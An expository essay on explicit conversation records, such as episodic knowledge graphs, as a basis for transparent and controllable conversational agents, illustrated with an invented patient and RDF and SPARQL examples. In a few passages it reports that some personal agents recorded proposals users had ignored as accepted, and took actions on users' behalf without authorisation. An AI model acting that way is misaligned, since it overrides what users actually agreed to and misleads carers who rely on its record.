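# Explicit Records of Conversation, Such as Knowledge Graphs, as a Means to Controllable and Transparent Human-Agent Collaboration

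## Where an agent keeps what it is told

A conversational agent is a program that talks with people in speech or text. An explicit record of conversation stores what people have told the agent, separately from the AI model that produces its replies. The record can be anything from a page of notes to a knowledge graph, which is a network of short statements about people, things and events. Researchers who favour such records argue that people can inspect and correct them and trace an entry to whoever said it, none of which is straightforward with what a model holds internally. Whether a record also improves the agent's answers is a separate question, but the literature often conflates the two.

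Suppose that Carla, who is recovering at home after a fall, tells an assistant on Monday that she walks around the house without her stick. On Wednesday she corrects herself and says she has needed the stick since the weekend. On Friday her carer asks the assistant how Carla is walking and what it bases the answer on. The assistant should reply that Carla walks with a stick and that she said so herself on Wednesday, and perhaps add that she had said otherwise on Monday. If the reply is wrong, the carer wants to correct it and have the correction last.

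Carla is invented, but agents of this kind are being developed for real patients. *A Conversational Agent for Structured Diary Construction* (Vossen, Báez Santamaría and Baier, 2024) describes an agent that chats regularly with patients and frail older people and builds a diary of their lives from the answers. It is intended to track how well people walk, eat or concentrate after a hospital stay and alert caretakers when something changes. Other intended uses are lifestyle coaching for type 2 diabetes and monitoring the side effects of cancer treatment, which often show up in daily life after treatment ends. Home sensors miss much of this information, such as a trip to the shops or a plan for next week, and cannot register how the patient feels about either. But the diary agent cannot independently check what happened. What the patient confirms counts as true for lack of other evidence, so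 it matters a great deal how the agent handles corrections.

### Hybrid intelligence and language models

The diary agent comes from a research programme called hybrid intelligence. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and achieves goals neither could reach alone. It sets out four challenges in building systems that collaborate with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and explain themselves. Memory matters most obviously to the tension between adapting and explaining, because a system that keeps adjusting to its users is hard to explain when its data, settings and concepts all shift and interact. Akata and colleagues conclude that the architecture has to keep track of those changes so that people can "trace back why a specific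 decision was made".

The programme received a Dutch government grant of €20 million over ten years, according to Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*. VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* describes one of the resulting applications, which gives lifestyle advice to people with diabetes and tries to improve the dialogue between patient, GP, nurses, specialists and pharmacists. With so many people involved, someone will eventually ask who said what. The field's annual conference, held in Brussels in 2026, included a workshop on health care. One contribution there dealt with consent when an AI system passes information between members of a care team, according to VU Amsterdam's *Chiara, Giacomo and Tommaso at HHAI 2026* (2026). Several disciplines take part in the field, but a scoping review of the conference literature, *Characterising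 HHAI as a research field* (2026), found that computer science still predominates.

Most conversational agents now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, or parameters, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The model generates each reply from these parameters and the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. It can therefore use what Carla said last week only if that information is put back into the window.

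An agent is the model plus the machinery around it, including whatever fetches last week's remark. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey, put the arrangement into two formulas. Simplified to a single agent, they are:

m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)

a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q)

Here M_t is everything in the agent's memory at time t, o_t is what the agent currently observes (such as the carer's question), and Q is the task. The retrieval step R picks out m_t, the part of memory that seems relevant. The policy π, which is mostly the language model, then turns m_t, o_t and Q into an action a_t, such as a reply. When the carer corrects an entry, she changes M_t, but her correction affects the reply only if R retrieves it and π uses it.

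### Five places for one fact

Carla's remark about her stick could be held in the model's parameters, in its internal activity while it processes a text, in the transcript, in written notes or in a knowledge graph. The work needed to access the remark varies a good deal among these.

| Place | To read the fact | To change it | To delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Question the model and judge its answers | Train the model further, or edit its weights | The same, with no entry whose absence anyone could check |
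| Internal activity | Probe the network with research tools | Alter the text and run the model on it again | Discard the state and run the model without the passage |
| Transcript | Search for the passages and read them | Add a correction, or rewrite the old words | Find and remove every passage that mentions it |
| Notes or summaries | Open the note | Rewrite the line | Remove the line and any copies |
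| Knowledge graph | Query for the statement | Take out one statement and put in another | Remove the statement and anything inferred from it |

A model's parameters hold what it absorbed in training, for instance that Utrecht is a Dutch city, but they contain no separate entry for Utrecht to look up. Researchers have methods for rewriting single facts inside a trained network, though how well these work is a matter for experiment. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate slightly in *HaluMem*, a benchmark for errors in memory systems, when they write that nobody can explicitly access, update or delete such knowledge. Still, these are laboratory methods that a carer cannot use. An ordinary assistant does not write Carla's remark into its parameters while she is talking, but a few research systems do something close to it. MemoryLLM, which the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026)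 classes as parametric memory, has a fixed-size pool of memory in the network's layers and updates it as new text comes in. Carla's remark about the stick would then be stored somewhere among the numbers in that pool.

Internal activity is more short-lived. As the model reads, it computes a set of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and it saves some of them in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again. Changing one fact here is hard because the facts have already mixed. If Monday's and Wednesday's remarks are both in the window, the numbers for Wednesday's depend partly on Monday's. Deleting Monday's numbers does not remove their influence on the rest, and the clean way to do that is to delete the sentence from the text and run the model again. The cache normally lasts no longer than the session, but some systems keep a compressed form of it for longer.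 *Toward Efficient Agents* calls this latent memory, meaning experience that is kept in the model's activations without changing its parameters.

The transcript records what Carla said in her own words, before anyone has interpreted it, and anyone who can read can check it. But it has no unit that corresponds to a fact. Monday's sentence and Wednesday's both remain in it, and the reader, whether a person or a model, has to work out that the later one replaces the earlier one. Carla may have called the stick "it", or the assistant may have repeated her first version back to her, so that there are now two passages to find. Transcripts also get long. The simulated users in Chen and colleagues' two test sets average about 1,500 and 2,600 turns of dialogue each, and in the longer set a user's history runs to around a million tokens, which is more than a carer will read. Agents commonly deal with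 the length by raw-history retrieval, which searches the unprocessed transcript for relevant passages and gives only those to the model.

To make notes, a program, often the language model itself, goes through the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. Most notes are short pieces of text with a date or other details attached. For Carla one line would do, and the carer could rewrite it in seconds. However, the program may choose the wrong thing to record. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, a user tells the assistant that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the memory still contains the earlier entry, "Good". Anyone who opens the notes can see that entry, but they have to know the patient to see that it is wrong. Summaries can also be hard to correct. "Carla is managing well at home" may rest on five separate remarks, and if one of them turns out to be false,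 it is not obvious what to edit.

A knowledge graph breaks the content into triples, which are statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Carla, lives in, Utrecht". Things are nodes in the graph, and relations are the links between them. *Extracting Triples from Dialogues for Conversational Social Agents* (Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speaker called Lenka who says "I have three white cats", which becomes the triple "lenka, have, three-white-cats". A query is a triple with a part missing, and the store returns whatever fits. The question "who is from Mexico", for example, becomes a triple without a subject. Carla's carer, or a program acting for her, can ask for every triple that links Carla to walking and get a short list back.

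W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the current draft of the main web standard for triples, treats a graph as a mathematical set, so adding or removing a triple produces a different graph, with no record of the earlier one. A designer who wants the carer to see that Carla changed her account must store that change as well. The new version of the standard makes this possible by allowing one triple to be the object of another. In the standard's own example, a graph records Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting that it is. Carla's Monday remark can be kept in the same way, as a record of what she said that doesn't assert it is true.

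A stored statement's provenance is the record of where it came from. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a standard for recording provenance, defines it more widely, as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which can be used to assess the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. An episodic knowledge graph stores statements along with who made each one, when, and with what attitude. The diary agent uses such a graph, which can record that a patient named Carl had lunch at home on 21 January 2024, that Carl is the source, that he was fairly certain (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and that he disapproved.

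Chen and colleagues argue that more structure does not always make a record easier to manage. They say that graphs take more work to build and maintain than plain text, and that an update which reaches some nodes or links but misses others can introduce new errors. Among the five memory systems they compare, they rate the manageability of the one without graph support as "excellent" and that of the other four as somewhere between fair and excellent. These ratings are the judgement of the benchmark's makers, not a measurement, but it is easy to see how a partial update could cause errors. If the agent inferred on Monday that Carla can manage the stairs alone, deleting the triple about the stick leaves that inference in the record.

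### Implicit and explicit memory

These places are usually sorted into implicit and explicit memory, and the clearest criterion comes from Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*. Memory is explicit if it has "an independent and controllable interface for storage or retrieval", and implicit if it arises as a by-product of the model's computation and can be reached only through that computation. Zhoubian and colleagues class the key-value cache as implicit, even though engineers can locate it in the computer's memory. Their reason is that the network's design fixes how the model reads the cache and provides no separate way to address or update an item.

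Zhoubian and colleagues consider only memory inside the model, and they leave out the parameters fixed in pretraining. Their test extends naturally to those parameters and to the notes, logs and graphs that an agent keeps outside the model. Parameters are implicit because they have no entry to look up or change, while notes and graphs are explicit because they come with operations of their own. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the basic operations on an agent's memory as write, read, update and delete. A saved transcript also counts as explicit, but only barely, because its operations apply to stretches of text and not to facts.

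The other caution is that explicit memory is not always readable. Zhoubian and colleagues count as explicit several kinds of module made entirely of numbers, including networks that send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks. Even if such a module has well-defined rules for access, a carer could not open it and find the stick. In hybrid intelligence, people must also be able to inspect and revise the records one unit at a time. Hu and colleagues make this part of their definition of token-level memory, which consists of discrete units stored outside the model's parameters. Even these records become implicit when the agent uses them, because it puts a note into the model's input and the model then processes the note as activations, like any other input.

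Hu and colleagues classify explicit memory by how its units are linked. Flat memory is an unordered collection or a sequence, such as a list of notes or a dialogue log. Planar memory links the units in a single layer, as a tree or a graph does. Hierarchical memory has several linked layers, such as summaries above raw documents. Many flat stores also keep, alongside each readable text, a list of numbers representing its meaning, which programs use to find passages similar to a question.

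Yang and colleagues go further and treat all of these as graphs. A running log is then a chain, and a store searched by similarity is a graph in which every item is connected to every other with varying strength. This is mathematically sound, but it does little to establish whether people can inspect or correct what is stored. If Carla's transcript is represented as a chain, the link between Monday and Wednesday means "came before". The carer needs a link that means "replaces", which a person or a program has to add.

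At the formal end, a graph comes with an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of the kinds of things and relations it may contain. The diary agent takes its vocabulary of daily activities from a World Health Organization classification of functioning and disability. An ontology helps an agent notice gaps in the record. For example, if a lunch should involve food and the graph contains none, the agent can ask what the patient ate. A list of notes doesn't show such gaps, but it can hold remarks that fit no category.

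### Transparency, control and explainability

Advocates of explicit records usually promise transparency, control and explainability together. They are different properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

Transparency means that people can see what the agent has recorded and how it is used. Control means that people can change the record and the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. Explainability means that the agent can give a true account of why it said or did something. Official documents make roughly similar distinctions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how the system reached a decision, and interpretability with why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user. NIST's definition of transparency is broader than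 the one used here because it includes design decisions and training data. Explainability, as defined here, covers both NIST's "how" and its "why". On control, AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024* (2024) outlines an international specification that covers observing a system's state, changing that state, and handing control over to a person.

Suppose Carla's carer opens the record on Friday and finds the line "walks without a stick", marked as something the assistant consults when giving advice. She corrects it. The next day the assistant still suggests an unaided walk to the shops, because it also searches the transcript, and Monday's sentence came up first. The carer has transparency without control. The reverse also happens, when Carla tells the assistant to forget what she said about the stick and it stops using the remark, but neither she nor her carer can see what else it has stored.

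Explainability can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose the record is correct and open to view, and edits to it generally take effect. The assistant advises Carla to stay indoors, and when the carer asks why, it cites Wednesday's entry about the stick. The entry exists, and its source and date are right. But the model might have given the same advice without the entry, because it learned in training to be cautious with older people. In that case the explanation is false. Provenance shows where a statement came from, but not whether it affected the reply. To find that out, the carer would have to remove the entry and ask again.

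## The theoretical argument for an explicit record

Vossen and colleagues begin their December 2024 paper on extracting triples from dialogue by claiming that when people and agents collaborate, an explicit understanding of the communication is "essential to create controllable and transparent agents". They defend this claim in only a few sentences, since most of the paper concerns how accurately programs turn conversation into triples. Their argument is that language models are good at social conversation but leave the knowledge exchanged implicit. An agent that records this knowledge, for instance as a knowledge graph, gains an episodic memory that programs can reason over with explicit rules. The record can also provide transparency and explainability.

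Those sentences leave a good deal unsaid. Written out so that the conclusion follows, the argument runs:

1. People can understand and control an agent only if they can see and change what it has taken from a conversation.
2. A language model alone holds this information implicitly, with no entry that people could look up or change.
3. An explicit record has such entries.
4. The agent behaves according to what the record contains.
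5. Nothing else gives people the same access.

Therefore, an agent needs an explicit record to be controllable and transparent.

Vossen and colleagues directly state only that the model's knowledge is implicit and that a graph would make it explicit. Their word "essential" is justified only if nothing else would work, and they offer no support for that. In the introduction, they write more cautiously that a record "can provide" transparency. They also use "control" in two senses. The abstract refers to controllable agents, but the introduction says the agent will have more control over the goals of the interaction. A diary agent that steers the chat towards a missing meal is controlling the conversation, but the patient may still have no way to change what it stores.

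### What a structured record permits

The simplest uses are looking up a fact, tracing it to a speaker and correcting it. If Carla's daughter and her physiotherapist also talk to the assistant, the carer can see from the names on the entries which of them said that Carla walks with a stick. She can then replace or delete that statement without changing the others.

People often hedge, deny things or answer indirectly, so Vossen and colleagues record the content of a claim separately from the speaker's perspective on it. They score the perspective for certainty, polarity (whether the speaker affirms or denies the claim) and sentiment. "Bob might be from England" becomes the triple "bob, be-from, england" with a certainty of 0.5. In another example, someone asked about living in New York replies that the city is too busy and loud. The triple contains the claim that the speaker likes living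 there, and the perspective records a denial, with a certainty of 0.5 because the speaker never actually said no.

This separation allows two people to take opposite views of one claim. Suppose Carla's daughter insists that her mother needs the stick and Carla says she doesn't. The graph needs only one triple, "Carla, needs, stick", with an affirmation from the daughter and a denial from Carla. A memory that overwrites old values would keep only the view of whoever spoke last. In *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination*, a seminar report by Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), Irene Celino describes a harder case, the diaries that psychiatric patients keep for therapy, which may mention imagined events and people. A therapist needs to see those entries, so the graph has to record them as the patient's reports, without asserting that they are true.

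A query that returns nothing can also reveal a gap in the record. If the carer asks who has checked Carla's blood pressure this week and no entry matches, the agent can ask someone. A search for similar passages, by contrast, usually returns its closest matches even if none answers the question. But an empty result only shows that the record has no such entry. The nurse may have taken the reading and told nobody, or may have mentioned it and the program that writes the record missed it.

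### Support from the theory of common ground

The main theoretical support comes from the psychology of language. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share, and argue that all joint action depends on it. People add to it through "grounding", in which one person presents an utterance and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?" On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until he has said "yeah" and she has answered "no". How much evidence people want depends on what they are doing, since they aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes". Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, repeated the number back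 more than 70% of the time.

When Carla corrects herself on Wednesday, the assistant may accept the correction with an "okay". That is decent evidence of understanding from a person, but weaker evidence from a language model. Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, warn of an "illusion of grounding", in which a system acknowledges information plausibly but later fails to use it. If Carla can open the record and find the new entry, she has evidence of what the assistant stored that doesn't depend on how well it talks. Clark and Brennan also point out that speech fades quickly, whereas a letter or an email remains for either partner, or a third party, to review. Carla's carer, who wasn't there on Wednesday, is one such third party.

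The theory also affects what the record should contain. According to *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), people who drop an assumption during a conversation know that they have dropped it, and this knowledge becomes part of their common ground. So the record should keep Monday's remark and mark it as withdrawn. It should also show whether one side accepted what the other proposed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. One user agrees, and another moves on without answering. When the next pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant may decline it only for the user who agreed. The paper also examines what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored in cases like this. Of the ignored proposals that the agents kept, 86% to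 100% were stored as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Common ground includes opinions and feelings as well as facts. *The Role of Personal Perspectives in Open-Domain Dialogue* (Báez Santamaría, Krause and colleagues, 2023) compared five collections of dialogue and found that statements made up 36% of conversational moves on average and opinions 23%. A record of facts alone would therefore miss much of what people tell each other. Báez Santamaría and colleagues also argue that shared memories strengthen social ties, and that an explicit memory lets the partners talk about the conversation itself and sort out misunderstandings. In their example, the remark "I heard that" refers back to an earlier claim.

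None of this shows that common ground requires a written record. People routinely establish it in face-to-face talk, which leaves nothing to review. They remember what was said and ask again if they are unsure, and an agent that searched its transcripts well could perhaps do the same. Clark and Brennan also hold that people minimize the joint effort of grounding. If opening the record takes more work than asking the assistant, most people will probably just ask.

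### Knowledge Objects

Carla mentioned her stick, but an assistant's advice also draws on habits of reasoning that nobody told it, such as when to worry about an older person's balance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, want people to be able to inspect these habits too. They use "implicit knowledge" to mean things people know but have never documented because the effort seemed greater than the benefit, such as failed experiments and debugging routines. Models absorb both good and bad patterns of this kind from their training data, and nobody has a source to check them against.

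Liu and colleagues propose to write these patterns down as Knowledge Objects. Each contains a claim or procedure, the evidence or reasoning behind it, its scope and limits, and who has validated it. Programs would extract these objects from the data that people and AI systems produce while working together, and experts would endorse, correct or reject them. In the worked example, a software company's assistant advises that managing database connections through a single shared object causes errors once a web service handles more than 100 requests a second. The evidence is 12 incident reports and load tests. Alice, a senior engineer, endorses the rule for web services. Six weeks later, her colleague Bob finds an exception and adds it to the limitations. Everyone who later consults the rule sees both contributions.

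The objects must be understandable, verifiable, traceable, controllable and reusable. Liu and colleagues stress that a claim can be understandable without being verifiable. A reader can follow a model's step-by-step explanation, but it may still be false or may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues therefore require each object to include a validation note.

Liu and colleagues answer five objections, some better than others. One is that knowledge graphs and company wikis already do this. They reasonably reply that those hold what people have deliberately documented, while Knowledge Objects hold what AI systems have learned and nobody has yet checked. They also deny that human checking would become a bottleneck, because not everything needs the same scrutiny (only 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles have passed the rigorous review required for "featured" status) and one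 engineer's check can spare 99 others the same work. Against the suggestion that AI systems could verify themselves, they argue that a model cannot detect errors it makes consistently, and that even a perfect checker could not take responsibility for the result. The argument about responsibility should still hold as models improve, though the one about errors may not.

Liu and colleagues are less convincing on design. They concede that existing memory systems could add validation, but say it would remain optional and easy to skip. This is a prediction about what developers will do, and it doesn't show that existing systems couldn't require validation. They answer the objection that structure will put users off by saying that the objects are backend infrastructure and that users can go on talking to the system as usual. But somebody has to look at an object to endorse it, and it is hard to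 see who will if the objects stay in the background. There is also no evidence yet that the scheme works. They leave it to pilot projects over the next year or two to find out whether validated objects reduce errors.

### Objections and replies

Some knowledge may not fit into any record. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. People ride bicycles without being able to say how they keep their balance, and recognise faces by features they could not list. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside to recognise it. Similarly, Carla's physiotherapist may see from how Carla crosses the room that she is likely to fall again, but be unable to say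 what in her movement shows it.

A record of conversation mostly avoids this problem, because it only has to hold what people managed to say. It can include the physiotherapist's warning under her name, without her reasons. The problem is more serious for the Knowledge Objects proposal. Liu and colleagues cite Polanyi when they attribute undocumented knowledge to the effort of writing it out, but his point was that people cannot put some of it into words. They do acknowledge that implicit knowledge is hard to give a fixed definition, so they instead specify the properties that a written claim must have. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that language models might also help to put implicit or context-dependent ideas into words. This could recover part of what people know, much as Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. Workers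 may also fear losing their professional value if they share what they know, as Celino mentions in her work on graphs of industrial know-how.

Polanyi also makes the stronger claim that every explicit statement relies on the reader's tacit understanding. This applies to any record. A physiotherapist can infer much more about Carla's strength and balance from "walks with a stick" than a neighbour can.

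A fixed vocabulary may also discard nuance. A program limited to one recognises only the relations on its list, and Vossen and colleagues found relations the hardest part of a triple to extract, because people often express them in long phrases. Mohapatra and colleagues note that speakers may also refer to the same place in different ways, such as "duck park" and the park next to the restaurant. They wrote 400 questions about two collections of dialogues, for example about the colour of the sofa in the TV room when several rooms had sofas. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered them from different kinds of record. It scored lower with a structured record based on an ontology than with the full dialogue in six of eight comparisons. On questions about location, it scored 38% with the structured record and 46% with the full dialogue in one collection, and 12% and 30% in the other.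 However, in all eight comparisons it did at least as well with the structured record as with transcript search, which can also lose detail by returning the wrong passage.

Báez Santamaría and colleagues propose storing the text together with the graph and linking each part of a triple to its place in the utterance. They would also let the vocabulary emerge from the conversations instead of fixing it beforehand. This preserves nuance but makes the record less orderly. If one entry says that Carla "uses a stick" and another that she "relies on a cane", a query for the first wording may miss the second, and somebody has to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

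If the original words have to be kept anyway, it is unclear what the graph adds. A carer can probably read a dated line of text more easily than a set of triples. Liu and colleagues define a Knowledge Object by its properties and not its type, so an entry in an ordinary agent memory would qualify if it had all five properties. By that standard, a note reading "Carla says she has needed her stick since the weekend", with the date and her name, does nearly everything a graph entry does.

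Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that small language models often fail to tell from a plain-text transcript whether a user accepted a proposal. They built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, and compared matched versions of each conversation. An agent succeeded on a pair only if it acted when the user had accepted the proposal and asked first when the user had ignored it. Given the full transcript, four small models succeeded on between 3% and 14% of the pairs. In a separate test, the models received only the assistant's proposals, with or without a label saying whether the user had accepted. The label raised the success rate from 9% to 34% for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 7% to 41% for DeepSeek-Flash, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stayed near zero. The conversations were synthetic and larger models might do better, but recording acceptance in a separate field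 helped some models act on a distinction they had mostly missed in the dialogue.

That field doesn't have to be in a graph. Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Grounding Layer, which includes a ledger that lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the dialogue shows this. A spreadsheet could hold this ledger. The objection from plain text therefore refutes the idea that the record must be a graph, but there is still a good case for explicit fields. A graph becomes more useful when many statements depend on one another, for example when the carer wants to find everything the agent has concluded from the remark about the stick.

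The most serious difficulty is that a record can be readable and still not cause what the agent does. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes explicit knowledge in a classical question-answering program. The program contains the statement "Paris is the capital of France", which an observer with access can read, and it answers "Paris" because it retrieved that statement. A language model has at most tacit knowledge, by which Budding means internal structures that also cause behaviour but take considerable interpretation to identify. According to Brian Cantwell Smith's 1982 thesis, quoted in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (2004), intelligent reasoning requires both structures that represent what the system knows and an internal process that "computes with" them.

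An agent that combines a language model with a graph separates these two parts, because the graph holds the statements but the model produces the reply. Experiments show that models sometimes don't follow the statements they are given. Knowledge Objects have the same weakness, because Alice can confirm that the rule about database connections is true without knowing whether the assistant was using it.

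Designers can force the connection for some kinds of behaviour. Grounding Layer has a gate that applies fixed rules to the ledger before the agent does anything consequential, such as turning down a sales pitch. When used with a memory system called LangMem, the complete layer cut unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. Such a gate suits actions because the system can check them at a definite moment. It is harder to see how it would work for advice given in passing, such as whether Carla should walk to the shops.

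### When the argument holds

The argument holds only if the record is accurate, the agent acts on it, and people can and do read and change it. Hermes and OpenJarvis show why accuracy comes first, because anyone who trusted their records would have believed that users had agreed to things they had ignored. If the agent doesn't act on its record, the carer's correction changes the entry but not what the agent does. And if nobody opens the record, or only an engineer can understand it, people have no more control over it than over the model's parameters. Whether a given system meets these conditions is an empirical question.

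Even where all three hold, "essential" is too strong. If control is defined as people being able to change the record, an agent without a record is uncontrollable by definition, which tells us little. In the ordinary sense, control means getting an agent to behave as people want, and there are other ways to do that, such as limiting its tools or making it ask before it acts. Chen and colleagues compared Grounding Layer with a version that applied the same authorisation rules and consulted the original dialogue but kept no ledger. Using the memory system MemOS, DeepSeek succeeded on 44% of the accepted-or-ignored pairs with the ledger and 27% without it. For Qwen, the difference was not significant.

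It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an agent can hardly do without a store of separate entries, with names and dates, if it has to carry Carla's correction forward for months and show her carer where it came from. The store need not be a graph. For controllable and transparent agents in general, the theory supports only the claim that an explicit record is helpful, and only for systems that meet the three conditions.

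## How a conversation becomes a knowledge graph

A record's accuracy depends on the program that turns speech into stored statements, a task that requires a decision at almost every phrase. The illustration below represents one lunch using the model that Vossen and colleagues designed for their diary agent. The people, dates and scores are invented.

On Monday 9 November 2026, Carla tells the agent, "I had lunch with my daughter at home yesterday. It was lovely." The next day her daughter Nina tells the same agent, "We did have lunch, but not at Mum's. We went to the café on the corner." On Wednesday Carla tells the agent, "That lunch with Nina was on Saturday, I think, not Sunday."

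### From words to triples

The program first picks out the event and whatever belongs to it. The resulting triples still contain Carla's own words, such as "I" and "yesterday", whose meaning depends on who is speaking and when. Reference resolution then replaces each phrase with an identifier for a particular person, thing or date.

| As extracted | After reference resolution |
|---|---|
| lunch, has actor, "I" | lunch1, has actor, Carla |
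| lunch, has actor, "my daughter" | lunch1, has actor, Nina |
| lunch, has place, "home" | lunch1, has place, Carla's home |
| lunch, has time, "yesterday" | lunch1, has time, 8 November 2026 |

"My daughter" is easy to resolve because the graph already lists Nina as Carla's only daughter. If there were two, the agent would have to ask or risk recording the wrong guest. "That lunch" is harder to resolve when Carla mentions it on Wednesday. If the agent doesn't recognise it as lunch1, it creates a second event, and the diary then shows lunches on both Saturday and Sunday, with no sign that Carla corrected anything. For this work, the diary agent relies on language models fine-tuned for narrow tasks, such as extracting triples and detecting emotions, and these models make mistakes.

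The lunch has its own identifier because a triple links only two things, and this lunch involves two people, a place and a date. The triples "Carla, ate-with, Nina" and "Carla, ate-at, home" would not show whether both belong to the same meal. Vossen and colleagues solve this with the Simple Event Model, a general vocabulary for describing events. They write an event e as a tuple (Y_e, A_e, P_e, T_e) of an activity, its actors, a place and a time.

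The model's specification, *The Simple Event Model Ontology* (2009), uses a more contentious example. During their 1947 "police action" in the Dutch East Indies, the Dutch presented themselves as liberators, but the Indonesian people saw them as occupiers. The Simple Event Model can represent each view and the authority that holds it. The diary agent uses the model only for who, what, where and when, and handles disagreement with a separate scheme.

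### Claims, mentions and perspectives

The program next wraps the triples in a named graph, which is a set of triples with an identifier, so that other triples can refer to it. This named graph is the claim. In Vossen and colleagues' own example, a lunch at a patient's home, one claim contains the whole event. That works until somebody disputes a detail. Nina agrees that the lunch took place and denies only that it was at her mother's, but a denial attached to the whole claim would deny the lunch as well. Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier (2022), in *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs*, instead treat a single triple as a claim. The illustration does the same for the place and the date:

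```
:claim1 { :lunch1 rdf:type sem:Event, icf:Lunch ;
                  sem:hasActor :Carla, :Nina . }
:claim2 { :lunch1 sem:hasPlace :CarlasHome . }
:claim3 { :lunch1 sem:hasTime :2026-11-08 . }
```

The prefix "sem" marks terms from the Simple Event Model, and "icf" marks activities from the World Health Organization's classification. Names that start with a colon and have no prefix are specific to this illustration.

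So far nothing shows who made these claims or whether anyone believes them. For that the diary agent uses GRaSP, short for Grounded Representation and Source Perspective. Fokkens, Vossen and colleagues (2017), in *GRaSP*, start from the observation that anyone who provides information chooses both what to include and how to present it. In the diary agent's version, a mention consists of the words in a particular utterance that refer to something. The mention denotes a claim and has an attribution, which gives the source and the source's perspective. Carla's mention of the place looks like this:

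```
:mention2 grasp:denotes :claim2 ;
          :saidOn :2026-11-09 ;
          grasp:hasAttribution :attr2 .
:attr2    prov:hasSource :Carla ;
          grasp:polarity :Realis ;
          grasp:certainty 1.0 .
```

A claim's polarity is "realis" if the speaker confirms it, "irrealis" if nobody has confirmed it yet (as with a plan), or "denied" if the speaker rejects it. Sentiment ranges from −1 to 1, and the emotion comes from a list of 27.

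"It was lovely" is recorded as the emotion "joy" in the attribution of Carla's first mention and adds nothing to the event itself. Báez Santamaría and colleagues treat "I like reading 1984" in much the same way. They record the claim that the speaker, Nicole, reads *1984*, and they record her liking it as a positive sentiment.

Nina's two sentences on Tuesday add one new claim, claim4, which puts the lunch at the corner café. They also add three mentions, so the graph now contains six:

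| Mention | Claim | Speaker | Said on | Polarity | Certainty | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | claim1: Carla and Nina had lunch | Carla | Monday | realis | 1.0 | joy |
| 2 | claim2: it was at Carla's home | Carla | Monday | realis | 1.0 | none |
| 3 | claim3: it was on 8 November | Carla | Monday | realis | 1.0 | none |
| 4 | claim1: Carla and Nina had lunch | Nina | Tuesday | realis | 1.0 | none |
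| 5 | claim2: it was at Carla's home | Nina | Tuesday | denied | 1.0 | none |
| 6 | claim4: it was at the corner café | Nina | Tuesday | realis | 1.0 | none |

### Asking who said so

Suppose the carer reads that Carla had lunch at home and wants to know who says so and how sure they were. A program can put this to the graph in SPARQL, the standard query language for triples:

```
SELECT ?speaker ?polarity ?certainty ?date
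WHERE {
  GRAPH ?claim { :lunch1 sem:hasPlace :CarlasHome }
  ?mention grasp:denotes ?claim ;
           :saidOn ?date ;
           grasp:hasAttribution ?attr .
  ?attr    prov:hasSource ?speaker ;
           grasp:polarity ?polarity ;
           grasp:certainty ?certainty .
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks for the database to fill. The GRAPH line finds the claim that the lunch was at Carla's home, the next three lines find every mention of it, and the last three look up the perspective of whoever made the mention. The answer has two rows:

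| speaker | polarity | certainty | date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | realis | 1.0 | 2026-11-09 |
| Nina | denied | 1.0 | 2026-11-10 |

The graph cannot determine who is right, but it lets the agent detect the conflict. One of the diary agent's standard questions is for conflicts and begins "But you told me before that".

### Correcting and deleting

Carla's correction on Wednesday adds claim5, which puts the lunch on 7 November, and two mentions. In one she denies claim3, the Sunday date, and in the other she affirms claim5. Both have a certainty of 0.7 because she said "I think". To find out what Carla now believes, a program takes her latest mention of each claim, which gives Saturday. The graph keeps all earlier claims and mentions, so Monday's mention still shows why the agent would have said Sunday if asked on Tuesday.

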